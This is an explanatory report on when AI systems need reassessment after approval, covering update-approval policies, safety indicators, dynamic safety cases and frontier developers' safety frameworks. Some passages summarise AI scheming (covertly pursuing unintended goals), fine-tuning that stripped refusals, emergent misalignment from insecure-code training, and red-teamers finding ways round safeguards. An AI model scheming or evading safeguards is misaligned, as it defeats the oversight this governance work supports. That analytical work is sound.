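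Medical devices get more outside scrutiny because independent organisations called notified bodies oversee many changes under EU medical device law. But that law has no direct equivalent of a substantial modification, so a manufacturer may have to judge the same update under two tests. The allowance will also have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

Even with advance approval, users may not know about a change, which was the problem in Ferrario and Hatherley's stroke example. The FDA recommends that a device's label mention the plan, and that manufacturers update the label with the changes they have made and the device's current performance. A provider that relies on Article 43(4) could do the same.

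### How acceptable updates add up

Even if every update passes its test, the system can become much worse. Suppose a developer may release an update if accuracy falls by no more than *d* percentage points compared with the previous version. If a₀ is the original accuracy and aₖ is the accuracy after *k* updates, the rule guarantees only that

aₖ ≥ a₀ − kd

With d = 1 and k = 10, a system that starts at 90% can fall to 80%. Its error rate doubles, even though no single update loses more than one point. A reviewer who sees only the tenth update would find a drop from 81% to 80% and have no reason to object.

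If the developer compares each version with the original instead, the guarantee becomes

aₖ ≥ a₀ − d

The number of updates no longer matters. The first update, at 89%, passes, and the second, at 88%, fails. The developer has to keep the original working and run it on the same cases as the new version, because a score from three years ago is not a fair reference if the patients or the scanners have changed since then.

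Comparing only with the original has a different weakness, because it doesn't protect later improvements. If updates raise accuracy from 90% to 95%, the next update could lower it to 89% and still pass. The FDA's recommendation to compare with both the original and the last version prevents such a sudden drop when both comparisons use the same margin. But accuracy could still fall from 95% to 89% one point at a time, with every update passing both tests. A developer that wants to keep its improvements should therefore also compare each new version with the best one approved so far.

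A similar chain can form between products, because under the FDA's 510(k) route a manufacturer gets a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the law requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The updated version can serve as a reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

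### The bio-creep study

Medical researchers call this gradual loss "bio-creep". It can happen in drug development when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same problem for software that classifies patients as having a disease or not. They considered an update acceptable if at least one of sensitivity and specificity improved and neither fell by more than five points.

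A manufacturer can defeat this rule with a series of updates that each look like a reasonable trade. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. After two updates, both measures were 1.25 points lower.

A test on a limited number of patients can also pass a bad update by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of doing so and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad updates gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Feng and colleagues therefore designed two policies that limit errors over a series of updates. Both require a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it. The first, BAC, limits the expected number of bad approvals within a set period. The second, BABR, tolerates more errors if the manufacturer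 also produces versions that are clearly better. The researchers compared these with four simpler policies.

| Policy | Final sensitivity if proposals slowly worsen | Final sensitivity if proposals rise and fall | Average sensitivity during retraining on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
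| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

Comparing each proposal only with the last version worked well when proposals rose and fell in quality, but lost about seven points on both measures when they slowly worsened. Comparing only with the original prevented most of that loss, but performed poorly when quality rose and fell, because it accepted versions that were better than the weak original and worse than recent ones. BAC and BABR came close to the best result in both cases.

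The stricter policies also delayed good updates. When the manufacturer retrained on a growing set of data, every policy that allowed updates reached a sensitivity of about 95% by the end. But average sensitivity over the whole period was almost ten percentage points lower under BAC and BABR than when the manufacturer released every update, so more patients would have gone undiagnosed in the meantime. Average sensitivity was far lower still when the manufacturer never released an update.

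The protection also fails if the versions' relative quality keeps changing, for instance when a version that works well for winter patients does badly in summer. In that simulation, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating, although the average difference over the period was only 2.5 points. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this weakness by studying approval policies for data that shift over time.

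These simulations used two measures and invented manufacturers, so they show how an approval rule can fail but not how often real devices have deteriorated this way. Feng and colleagues also concluded that BAC and BABR could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that experts do a full review every couple of years and that manufacturers use an automatic policy in between. An assurance plan can apply the same idea by giving every advance approval an expiry date.

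### Whether this suits general-purpose models

A change control plan needs a list of likely changes and a set of measures that show whether the system still does its job. Both are hard to write for a general-purpose model. A developer may change the training data, the training method and the tools in a single release, and customers use the model for tasks that nobody tested. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, its behaviour got worse in conversations unrelated to code, so the model could have passed a protocol that tested only coding.

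New abilities also make advance approval difficult. In the FDA's intensive care example, retraining unexpectedly enabled the software to predict instability, and the manufacturer had to apply again before advertising this ability. The manufacturer could also have left the ability out of the product. The developer of a chatbot has less control, because users can exploit a new ability, such as finding security flaws, as soon as they discover it.

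AI agents raise the same difficulty between releases because they can adapt while they work. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on such changes in behaviour. Providers therefore have little help deciding which adaptations they could validly describe in advance.

Approvers can best answer these doubts by setting conditions on the results instead of listing the changes. Feng and colleagues let simulated manufacturers propose any modification, and treated each proposal as an entirely new model that had to pass tests on the same measures. The list of changes then matters much less, but the measures have to cover everything important.

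Advance approval is feasible for a product with a narrow purpose, even if it contains a general-purpose model. Suppose a hospital uses a language model only to draft discharge letters. It could collect several hundred past cases, have the model draft a letter for each, and count the missing medicines and invented facts. It could then approve in advance any replacement model that makes no more of these errors than the original or the best version since. The approval would lapse if someone gave the model a new tool, access to other records or a different group of users, because the tests would no longer cover how the hospital uses it.

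Developers of general-purpose models can use the method for changes that are supposed to leave behaviour as it was, such as quantization or a faster version of a filter. A change would pass if refusals, dangerous abilities and performance on a broad set of tasks stayed within fixed limits of the snapshot the developer originally assessed. The method does not suit a release meant to make the model more capable, because such a release deliberately changes the results on which the approval was based. The FDA notes that more comprehensive testing can support a broader range of planned changes, so the range could widen as tests improve, but until then a major new model needs its own assessment.

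## When does an unchanged system need reassessment?

An approval depends on assumptions about who uses the system, what they put into it, who attacks it and how well the original tests measured the danger. Any of these assumptions can fail while the software stays the same.

### How an approval goes out of date

*AssuranceOps*, an article by DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, gives the hypothetical example of a vision model that helps an autonomous ship spot obstacles. Fog and glare make the images harder to read, the camera slowly wears out, a new port contains unfamiliar objects, and the crew starts to rely on the model in unsafe ways. The model's inputs and the way people use it have changed, even though the model itself has not. Hospitals have the same problem with software that reads scans. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes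 ACR Assess-AI, which monitors such software across several healthcare facilities using automated checks and expert review.

An unchanged system may also need reassessment when people discover new ways to attack it. Customers could already fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo when Qi and colleagues discovered how cheaply this removed its refusals. The service had not changed, but an approval that relied on those refusals now had much less evidence to support it.

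Someone may also find a better way to draw out a model's abilities. Sclar and colleagues' experiment with prompt formats shows how far a single test can underestimate those abilities. If approval depends on the model being unable to do something dangerous, a better prompting method is a reason to repeat the test.

A new law can change the standard a system must meet. For example, the AI Act's 2030 deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities applies even to unmodified systems. Their old test results may still be accurate, but they may not address the Act's requirements for record-keeping or human oversight.

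Sometimes people find out only later that the approval was weak from the start. Google DeepMind published a safety case (an assurance case about safety) arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. Google DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini did not have both. Six outside reviewers examined the safety case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

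The reviewers objected that severe harm does not require stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In each case one bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone hiding it. Even a perfect test of a model's stealth would not rule out this kind of harm.

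The reviewers also listed eleven components that a deployed system would probably have, and found that Google DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. Web access, memory and retrieved documents could give the same model more situational awareness than it showed in the tests. A customer may add such tools without the model's developer knowing.

These objections are reasons to re-examine the argument, but not evidence that Gemini is dangerous. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on release. They also noted that the safety case was meant to remain valid for the model's immediate successors within four months, but set no measurable conditions for when it would stop being valid. With such conditions, a later reader would have known which discoveries should prompt a reassessment.

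### What to do with an emerging risk

An emerging risk is one that was unknown or seemed minor at approval and has since appeared or grown. Suppose MITRE's hospital robot identifies patients partly by their faces. In winter more patients wear masks, and nurses twice catch the robot about to use the wrong record.

Someone must first record the risk, with the date, the software version, the source of the report and the claims it might affect. The two near misses belong in the record even though no patient came to harm.

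The team then estimates the risk. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, breaks the expected loss from a failure into three factors:

expected loss per use = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

If the robot confuses one masked patient in 2,000, and one in ten of these mistakes gets past the nurses and harms the patient, the probability of harm is one in 20,000 for each masked patient it visits. A better camera would lower the first factor in the formula, and an extra check by a nurse would lower the second. Severity fits into the formula only if people can measure it, for example in money or hours of delay. The team should describe other kinds of harm separately.

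Early estimates usually depend on very few cases, so the team should report an upper limit as well as a best guess. If a safeguard works in all 25 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate still extends to 13.7%.

Next, the team compares the estimate with the level of risk that the approver accepted. If that level was one harm in 100,000 visits, the risk to masked patients is five times the accepted level. If the original assurance case never stated a level, people will have to argue about what the approver would have tolerated, and by then the hospital will already depend on the robot.

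Each risk also needs a named owner with a deadline and enough authority to restrict the system. For severe or irreversible harms, Srivastava would not let anyone who evaluated the system, or who owns the business that runs it, approve it.

The owner can then accept the risk, reduce it or escalate it:

- **Accept:** The estimate, including its uncertainty, is within the agreed level. The owner records the reason and a date for looking at it again.
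- **Reduce:** A repair can bring the risk down. Nurses might scan the wristband of every masked patient, and the hospital would test whether this works when the ward is busy.
- **Escalate:** The owner lacks the authority to decide, or no available repair is good enough. Someone more senior decides, and in the meantime the robot does not visit masked patients.

Srivastava also suggests default responses. If a severe harm occurs, the operator stops the system pending a review. Repeated near misses of the same kind lead to a repair and an independent retest. If alerts arrive faster than staff can read them, the staff escalate the problem. Srivastava offers these responses as illustrations, and nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

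If the original assessors never considered masks, the two near misses would be enough to start a reassessment under the framework by Kapusta and colleagues.

### Calendar reviews and event-driven reviews

A calendar review takes place on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. The EU Code's six-month rule for some Model Reports is an example. Calendar reviews are useful mainly because they can catch slow changes that nobody reported. Their main weakness is that a problem appearing at a random time goes unreviewed for six months on average if reviews are yearly. Reviewers who find nothing several times in a row may also become careless.

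An event-driven review starts when something specific happens. *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) allows both scheduled and event-driven reviews of US government computer systems. NIST has since moved this guidance into its main risk management guide. According to Federal News Network's *NIST tells agencies how to get ready for continuous monitoring*, the possible triggers include information about new threats, new mission requirements, significant changes in the system's surroundings, and monitoring results beyond a set limit. They also include a change in the official who authorises the system, which is sensible because the new official has not personally accepted the risk.

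Reviews triggered by events miss gradual changes. If a system's accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point each month, no single month stands out, but after three years accuracy has fallen by 3.6 points. These reviews also depend on someone noticing and reporting the trigger, and a lack of alerts may mean either that the system is fine or that the monitor is broken.

Srivastava therefore combines four activities, each of which covers some of what the others miss.

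| Activity | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | Whether the evidence and the approval are still current | Sudden problems between reviews |
| Continuous monitoring | Whether a measurement has crossed its limit | Harms that nobody measures |
| Scheduled challenge, in which testers deliberately cause failures | Whether safeguards and monitors still work | Failures that the testers did not think of |
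| Event-driven reassessment | Whether particular evidence still holds after an event | Slow changes and unreported events |

Each piece of evidence has a review date and a list of what it depends on. Reviewers reassess it on that date or when a listed item changes, whichever comes first. For the highest-priority risks, Srivastava suggests daily automated checks, weekly review by a person, monthly tests of the safeguards, and an approval that lasts at most 90 days. For the lowest-priority risks, the checks are monthly, the reviews and tests are yearly, and the approval lasts up to a year. These intervals are not based on data, so each organisation would have to justify its own.

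### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the assurance case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds as written. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires such indicators (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). The share of patients the hospital robot misidentifies would be a safety performance indicator, because the assurance case claims that this share is low, while the robot's average speed would normally be an ordinary performance figure.

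Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as accidents. Leading indicators, such as how often a model was unsure of its answer, give early warning. They matter because a system can become more dangerous long before anyone gets hurt. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call one version of this *practical drift*, in which operators relax a safeguard slightly to save time, nothing bad happens, and they relax it again. They may not think of these adjustments as modifications, so nobody starts a change review.

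Their example, with invented numbers, is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. One safeguard switches off the AI vision system when it loses track of the centre line. In 32 tests before release, the safeguard worked 24 times, so the estimate of its reliability was 24/32, or 75%. Operators then let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts. By the original standard, it now fails in four of ten cases, and Denney and Pai combine the old and new results:

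(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71.4%

The four failures also suggest that the runway markings are hard to see more often than expected. Together, these changes raise the estimated probability of leaving the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The risk remains in the "low" category, so a manager who saw only the category would not notice that it had risen by half. If the operators also delay the emergency brakes, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original figure and above the approved level, even though there may not have been an accident.

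### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case links such indicators to the claims they support, so that a failed indicator marks the affected claims for review. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the idea in 2015. If the hospital robot misidentified too many patients, reviewers would re-examine the claim that it matches patients correctly, and then the broader claim that readings reach the right record. They would keep the claim that its camera measures a pulse accurately.

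The simplest version treats a claim as either valid or in doubt. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, written with two colleagues, instead calculate how much confidence a claim deserves. They divide it into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. If an indicator passes *r* times and fails *s* times,

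b = r / (r + s + 2),  d = s / (r + s + 2),  u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Nine passes and one failure give a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.17. More observations reduce the uncertainty. The method then combines these values with the earlier confidence in the claim. Passes raise confidence slowly, while failures lower it immediately and by more than they would under standard probability theory.

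The researchers demonstrated this in a driving simulator with software that detects traffic cones. When the software missed cones, belief in the claim about its performance fell, then slowly recovered. The simulator had the position of every cone, so it could count the ones the software missed. A monitor in a car on a real road would not have those positions and would have to rely on indirect signs of missed cones.

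Denney and Pai have built a preliminary tool that imports data from simulations or sensors and shows in red or green whether each indicator meets its threshold. It can show which claims need attention, but people still have to decide what to change. A faulty sensor or a badly chosen threshold may also turn an indicator red. Ratiu and colleagues therefore add indicators that check whether the original ones are working.

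The idea is less developed for the most advanced AI models. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could keep such a case current. After release, a team of testers keeps looking for ways round the model's safeguards, and the developer pays outsiders for the methods they find. The developer estimates the risk by combining measurements of how long it takes to get harmful answers with a model of how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend. It also forecasts the risk one month ahead, because it assumes that repairs take up to a month. If the forecast approaches the agreed limit, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the risk exceeds that limit.

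Clymer and colleagues set out the argument and the calculations, but they did not maintain a safety case for a real model in service. Their estimate also depends on experts' guesses about how attackers behave. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) leaves for future work how to update confidence from indicators after release. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, found that most papers on monitoring offer separate safeguards without connecting the results to documents an auditor could use.

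Company policies can also be vague about what triggers a reassessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one under which safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and calls for more detail on what would make an update necessary. Setting a threshold for an indicator in advance would specify this.

### Choosing a threshold for an alarm

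A threshold that is too strict causes constant false alarms, and one that is too loose misses real problems. Suppose a hospital has accepted an error rate of 2% for an AI system. Each week staff check 1,000 randomly chosen cases, and an alarm goes off if more than 3% are wrong, which means at least 31 errors. If errors are independent and the true error rate is *p*, the probability of an alarm in a given week is

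P(alarm) = Σ C(1000, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 31 to 1000

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 1,000.

| True error rate | Alarm in a given week | At least one alarm in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (accepted) | 1.3% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 13% | 44% |
| 3% | 45% | 91% |
| 4% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

The alarm is very good at catching a rise to 4%. But a false alarm rate of 1.3% a week adds up over a year:

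1 − (1 − 0.0127)⁵² ≈ 48%

A system that is working exactly as approved has almost a 50% chance of setting off at least one alarm a year. With 20 independent indicators of this kind, about 22% of weeks would have at least one false alarm, which is too often for every alarm to lead to a full reassessment.

Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a problem persists. If the hospital waits for two bad weeks in a row, the chance of a false alarm during the year falls from 48% to about 0.8%. The chance of catching a rise to 4% within the first two weeks is still 89%. Waiting allows at least one more week of errors, so this rule suits mistakes that are easy to correct. Alternatively, staff could respond to the first alarm by checking another 1,000 cases straight away.

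The calculation also assumes that staff can recognise an error and that errors do not come in groups. If one faulty scanner spoils 40 cases in a week, the alarm will go off even though the AI system is no worse. The alarm may still be useful, but the problem needs a different repair.

An alarm prevents harm only if people act on it. Srivastava multiplies the chance that a failure is detected by the chance that people respond in time and the chance that the response works. If these are 90%, 80% and 80%, the hospital stops only about 58% of failures before they cause harm.

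### Why rare, severe harms escape this method

Suppose a system causes a death in one case out of 100,000, and the rate then doubles. A weekly sample of 1,000 cases, or 52,000 a year, would contain an average of about 0.5 deaths a year before the change and one after it. The chance of a year without a death in the sample would be 59% before the change and 35% after, so such a year would be only weak evidence that the risk had not doubled. If the system handled a million cases a week, about 20 people would die each week at the higher rate, and most weekly samples would still contain none of those deaths.

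A larger sample helps only up to a point. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below *p*, the number of trials without a failure, *n*, must be large enough that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Srivastava puts the number of trials needed at 2,995 for a rate of one in 1,000. A rate of one in 100,000 would need about 300,000 trials, which would take nearly six years at 1,000 cases a week. By then the users and their habits would probably have changed, so the early results would no longer describe the current risk.

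For severe harms, a plan should treat a single event or serious near miss as a reason for reassessment. It can also track how often the safeguards between a fault and the harm fail, since these failures are more common than the harm itself. Testers don't have to wait for an accident to measure this. They can deliberately cause faults and count how often each safeguard stops them.

Combining those results requires knowing whether the failures are independent. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 times. If they share a power supply, a software library or an overworked nurse, they could fail together as often as once in 100. Srivastava recommends assuming that safeguards may fail together unless a test with both impaired shows otherwise.

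## When do frontier AI developers reassess released models?

Frontier AI developers have promised to reassess released models in the EU's Code of Practice and in their own safety policies. The Code is more exact about timing than the policies. The legal duties behind it took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could begin to enforce them on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The companies' policies address similar topics, but each company writes its own and can change it.

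### Light checks and full assessments

Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's Code combines quick tests with occasional full assessments. Signatories run the quick tests, which may be automated, at trigger points they choose. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a wider release, a new tool, or an increase in the computing time allowed per answer. The Code sets no minimum number of trigger points, but each signatory has to describe and justify them in its safety framework, the document that sets out its general procedures.

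The quick tests do not have to meet the Code's quality standards for evaluations, so developers can run them often. Signatories combine the results with monitoring data and information about serious incidents, and then decide whether to widen the assessment or repeat it in full.

A signatory must carry out a full assessment before it places a model on the market and whenever the Model Report needs an update. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. The signatory may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still fits. Without this option, a signatory that updates its model every month could hardly start from scratch each time, because the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations.

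### What reopens a Model Report

Under Measure 7.2 of the Code, the signatory explains in its Model Report why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For example, a developer might accept a model's knowledge of biology because a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in tests and the model cannot order materials online. Useful conditions would be that the filter blocks less than 97% in a monthly test, or that someone connects the model to a purchasing tool. If the developer writes only that its safeguards might become ineffective, staff will argue later about what counts as ineffective. The Code does not require measurable conditions. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro criticised the safety case for lacking them.

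Measure 7.6 requires an update when the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions listed in advance has come true.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially or are about to, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer.
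3. People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. New developments suggest that the old assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because much better tests now exist.

A change in use, an incident or a better test can therefore prompt a reassessment even if the model itself hasn't changed. The incident can involve another company's model. If one chatbot helps somebody make a weapon, every signatory with a comparable model has a reason to reassess its own.

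The time the Code allows for a reassessment depends on whether the developer caused the change. If a signatory wants to let its model operate a web browser, and this would materially change what the model can do, it must finish the full assessment and update the Model Report before customers get the browser. If a researcher publishes a way round the model's filters, the signatory only has to finish within "a reasonable amount of time". This is fair in principle, since a company can postpone its own update but not a discovery. But the Code sets no outer limit, so reassessing a model already in service could take a long time. A separate duty to restrict a model with unacceptable risks still applies in the meantime.

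Signatories send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim version with its main reasons for going ahead.

Signatories decide for themselves whether a change is material. If the earlier report contains specific conditions, the AI Office can more easily question that decision by checking whether any of them has been met.

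### The six-month rule

If a model is among a signatory's most capable on the market, the signatory must also provide an updated Model Report at least every six months. Any one of three exceptions removes this duty:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report.
- The signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the signatory has identified.

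The first exception removes much of the benefit of a calendar review, which is to catch slow changes in the risks of an unchanged model. Signatories must still monitor the model and respond to what they find, but they have no deadline for reviewing the evidence as a whole again.

The exception for an upcoming model saves work on a report that a newer one will soon supersede. But the older model may stay in service for a long time, and the six-month rule stops applying to it if it is no longer among the developer's most capable models after the new release. The Code also does not cover what happens if the launch is delayed.

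OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, publicly summarizes how the company follows the Code, but its wording is looser than the Code's. OpenAI promises to *determine* every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report, and it considers an update unnecessary if their capabilities have not materially changed. This exception does not mention the models' tendencies or means of acting. If OpenAI gave a model access to users' email without making it more capable, OpenAI's exception would still apply, but the Code's would not. OpenAI also writes that it "may from time to time" run light tests at trigger points, while the Code makes such tests part of a continuous duty. The difference may be only in the wording, because the full framework that signatories give the AI Office can be more detailed than a public summary.

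Under Measure 1.3, signatories must also review the framework itself at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the framework or their adherence to it has been or will be materially undermined. The review covers whether the procedures suit the models expected over the next year and whether staff have followed them, so it could reveal a missed update to a Model Report.

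### Models that count as similarly safe

Developers often release smaller or cheaper versions of models they have already assessed. The Code lets them do less work on a new model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The new model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way it could cause the harm in question. It must also score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Finally, the developer must know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

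If the model qualifies, the signatory does not have to bring in outside evaluators to test the model or publish a summary of the Model Report. It still has to explain to the AI Office how the model meets the criteria.

The benchmarks are a better check on what a model can do than on how it behaves. A developer that compared only capability scores could overlook a change like the one Betley and colleagues caused in GPT-4o. The rule about other differences also covers behaviour, but it applies only to differences the developer knows about.

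The reference model must either have gone through a full assessment or have reached the market before the Commission published this part of the Code in July 2025. A developer can therefore compare a new model with an older one that never went through the Code's assessment, as long as it knows the older model well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. On a natural reading, the rule also prevents a chain of exemptions in which each model is slightly more capable than the last, because a model that skipped parts of the assessment could not be the next reference. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, and the newer model can stay in service during that time.

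### Three company policies compared

OpenAI credits METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with first proposing responsible scaling policies, which tie a developer's safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

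| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capability | Release of a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed | Any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by an existing safeguards report | A new version with meaningful new abilities or better performance that could undermine the case for accepting its risks |
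| Compute | No trigger | No trigger | No trigger |
| Time | A Risk Report on all public models every 3 to 6 months | No fixed interval for a model | No fixed interval for a model, but periodic reviews once a model reaches a certain level of stealth and situational awareness |
| Change in deployment | No separate trigger | Fine-tuning access, released weights or major new features, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | No separate trigger for released models, though reviewers consider the scale of a deployment |
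| Evidence against safeguards | No separate trigger, but each Risk Report covers how well safeguards work | Reasonable evidence that they are failing leads to a review | Monitoring may lead to an updated safety case |
| Incident | No separate trigger | No separate trigger, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* gives serious incidents as a reason to update a Model Report | Information about incidents may lead to an updated safety case |
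| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The "appropriate governance function" |
| What it publishes | Risk Reports with some redactions, and analyses of certain individual models | Tests, results and reasons for major deployments | No commitment to publish individual assessments, but it aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

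All three companies promise a new assessment when a model becomes much more capable, but they promise less when new information emerges about an unchanged model. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports partly make up for this, because each one covers every model publicly available at the time, including old ones. But if somebody defeated a safeguard the day after a report came out, the policy would not require a new published analysis for up to six months. The law may require Anthropic to act sooner, since the company handles its legal duties in separate documents.

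OpenAI has the clearest rule about failing safeguards, but no fixed schedule for reassessments that could catch failures nobody notices. It also states that a model it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from one below its "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This is usually sensible, because OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities on versions that almost never refuse, so a modified model that lost its refusals would not reveal much that the tests had missed. However, if a dangerous ability was removed by unlearning, quantization can restore it, and tests of the original model might not reveal this. OpenAI makes an exception where it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability, but this would help only if OpenAI recognised that quantization could have this effect.

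Google DeepMind describes the most systematic check of updates. After further training, staff compare the new version with the last one that had a full test of dangerous capabilities. They consider the new version's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and may run shorter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. They repeat the full test if the gains could undermine the earlier judgement. Google DeepMind calls such an update a "substantial modification", using its own definition rather than the AI Act's.

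The company also sets alert thresholds slightly below its danger thresholds, so that a model does not cross a danger threshold unnoticed before the next full test. When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts estimate how close it is to real danger and prepare a response. If they judge that it is still far away, they may move the alert threshold. Moving it is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but outsiders would need to see the evidence to know that the company was not just avoiding an inconvenient warning.

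All three companies usually make the decision internally. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the company, must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead rests largely on a comparison with the risks from other companies' models. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google DeepMind for a thin section on governance and limited accountability to outsiders. A reassessment trigger is also of little use without staff who have the time and skill to respond to it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI says that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

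### Rules that developers loosened

Anthropic used to tie full assessments to compute and time. In October 2024, it made them due after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms, or six months of improvements made after the main training. The time limit had previously been three months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. This is a fair reason, but a model can gain new tools and abilities in the extra three months. The current policy no longer includes the compute trigger.

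Anthropic made a larger change to what it would do after a bad result. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. In February 2026 it separated the plans it expects to carry out alone from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following by itself. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

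Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Otherwise, it may publish a Risk Report that finds a high risk and still go ahead, provided it explains why the benefits justify doing so. Compared with the old policy, the public may learn more, but a bad reassessment is less certain to prevent Anthropic from going ahead.

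OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, so an increase in a model's power to persuade no longer triggers an assessment under that policy. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It planned to rely on usage rules and monitoring instead. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society also has to respond, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

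The EU Code has since revived the subject by requiring signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. If it relies on monitoring, it may not discover that a model is more persuasive until people have used it.

Fortune (2025) reports that under the same revision OpenAI would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm the other developer's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. In *OpenAI rewrote its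 Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch considers the revision clearly better than the old text but objects that it does not specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

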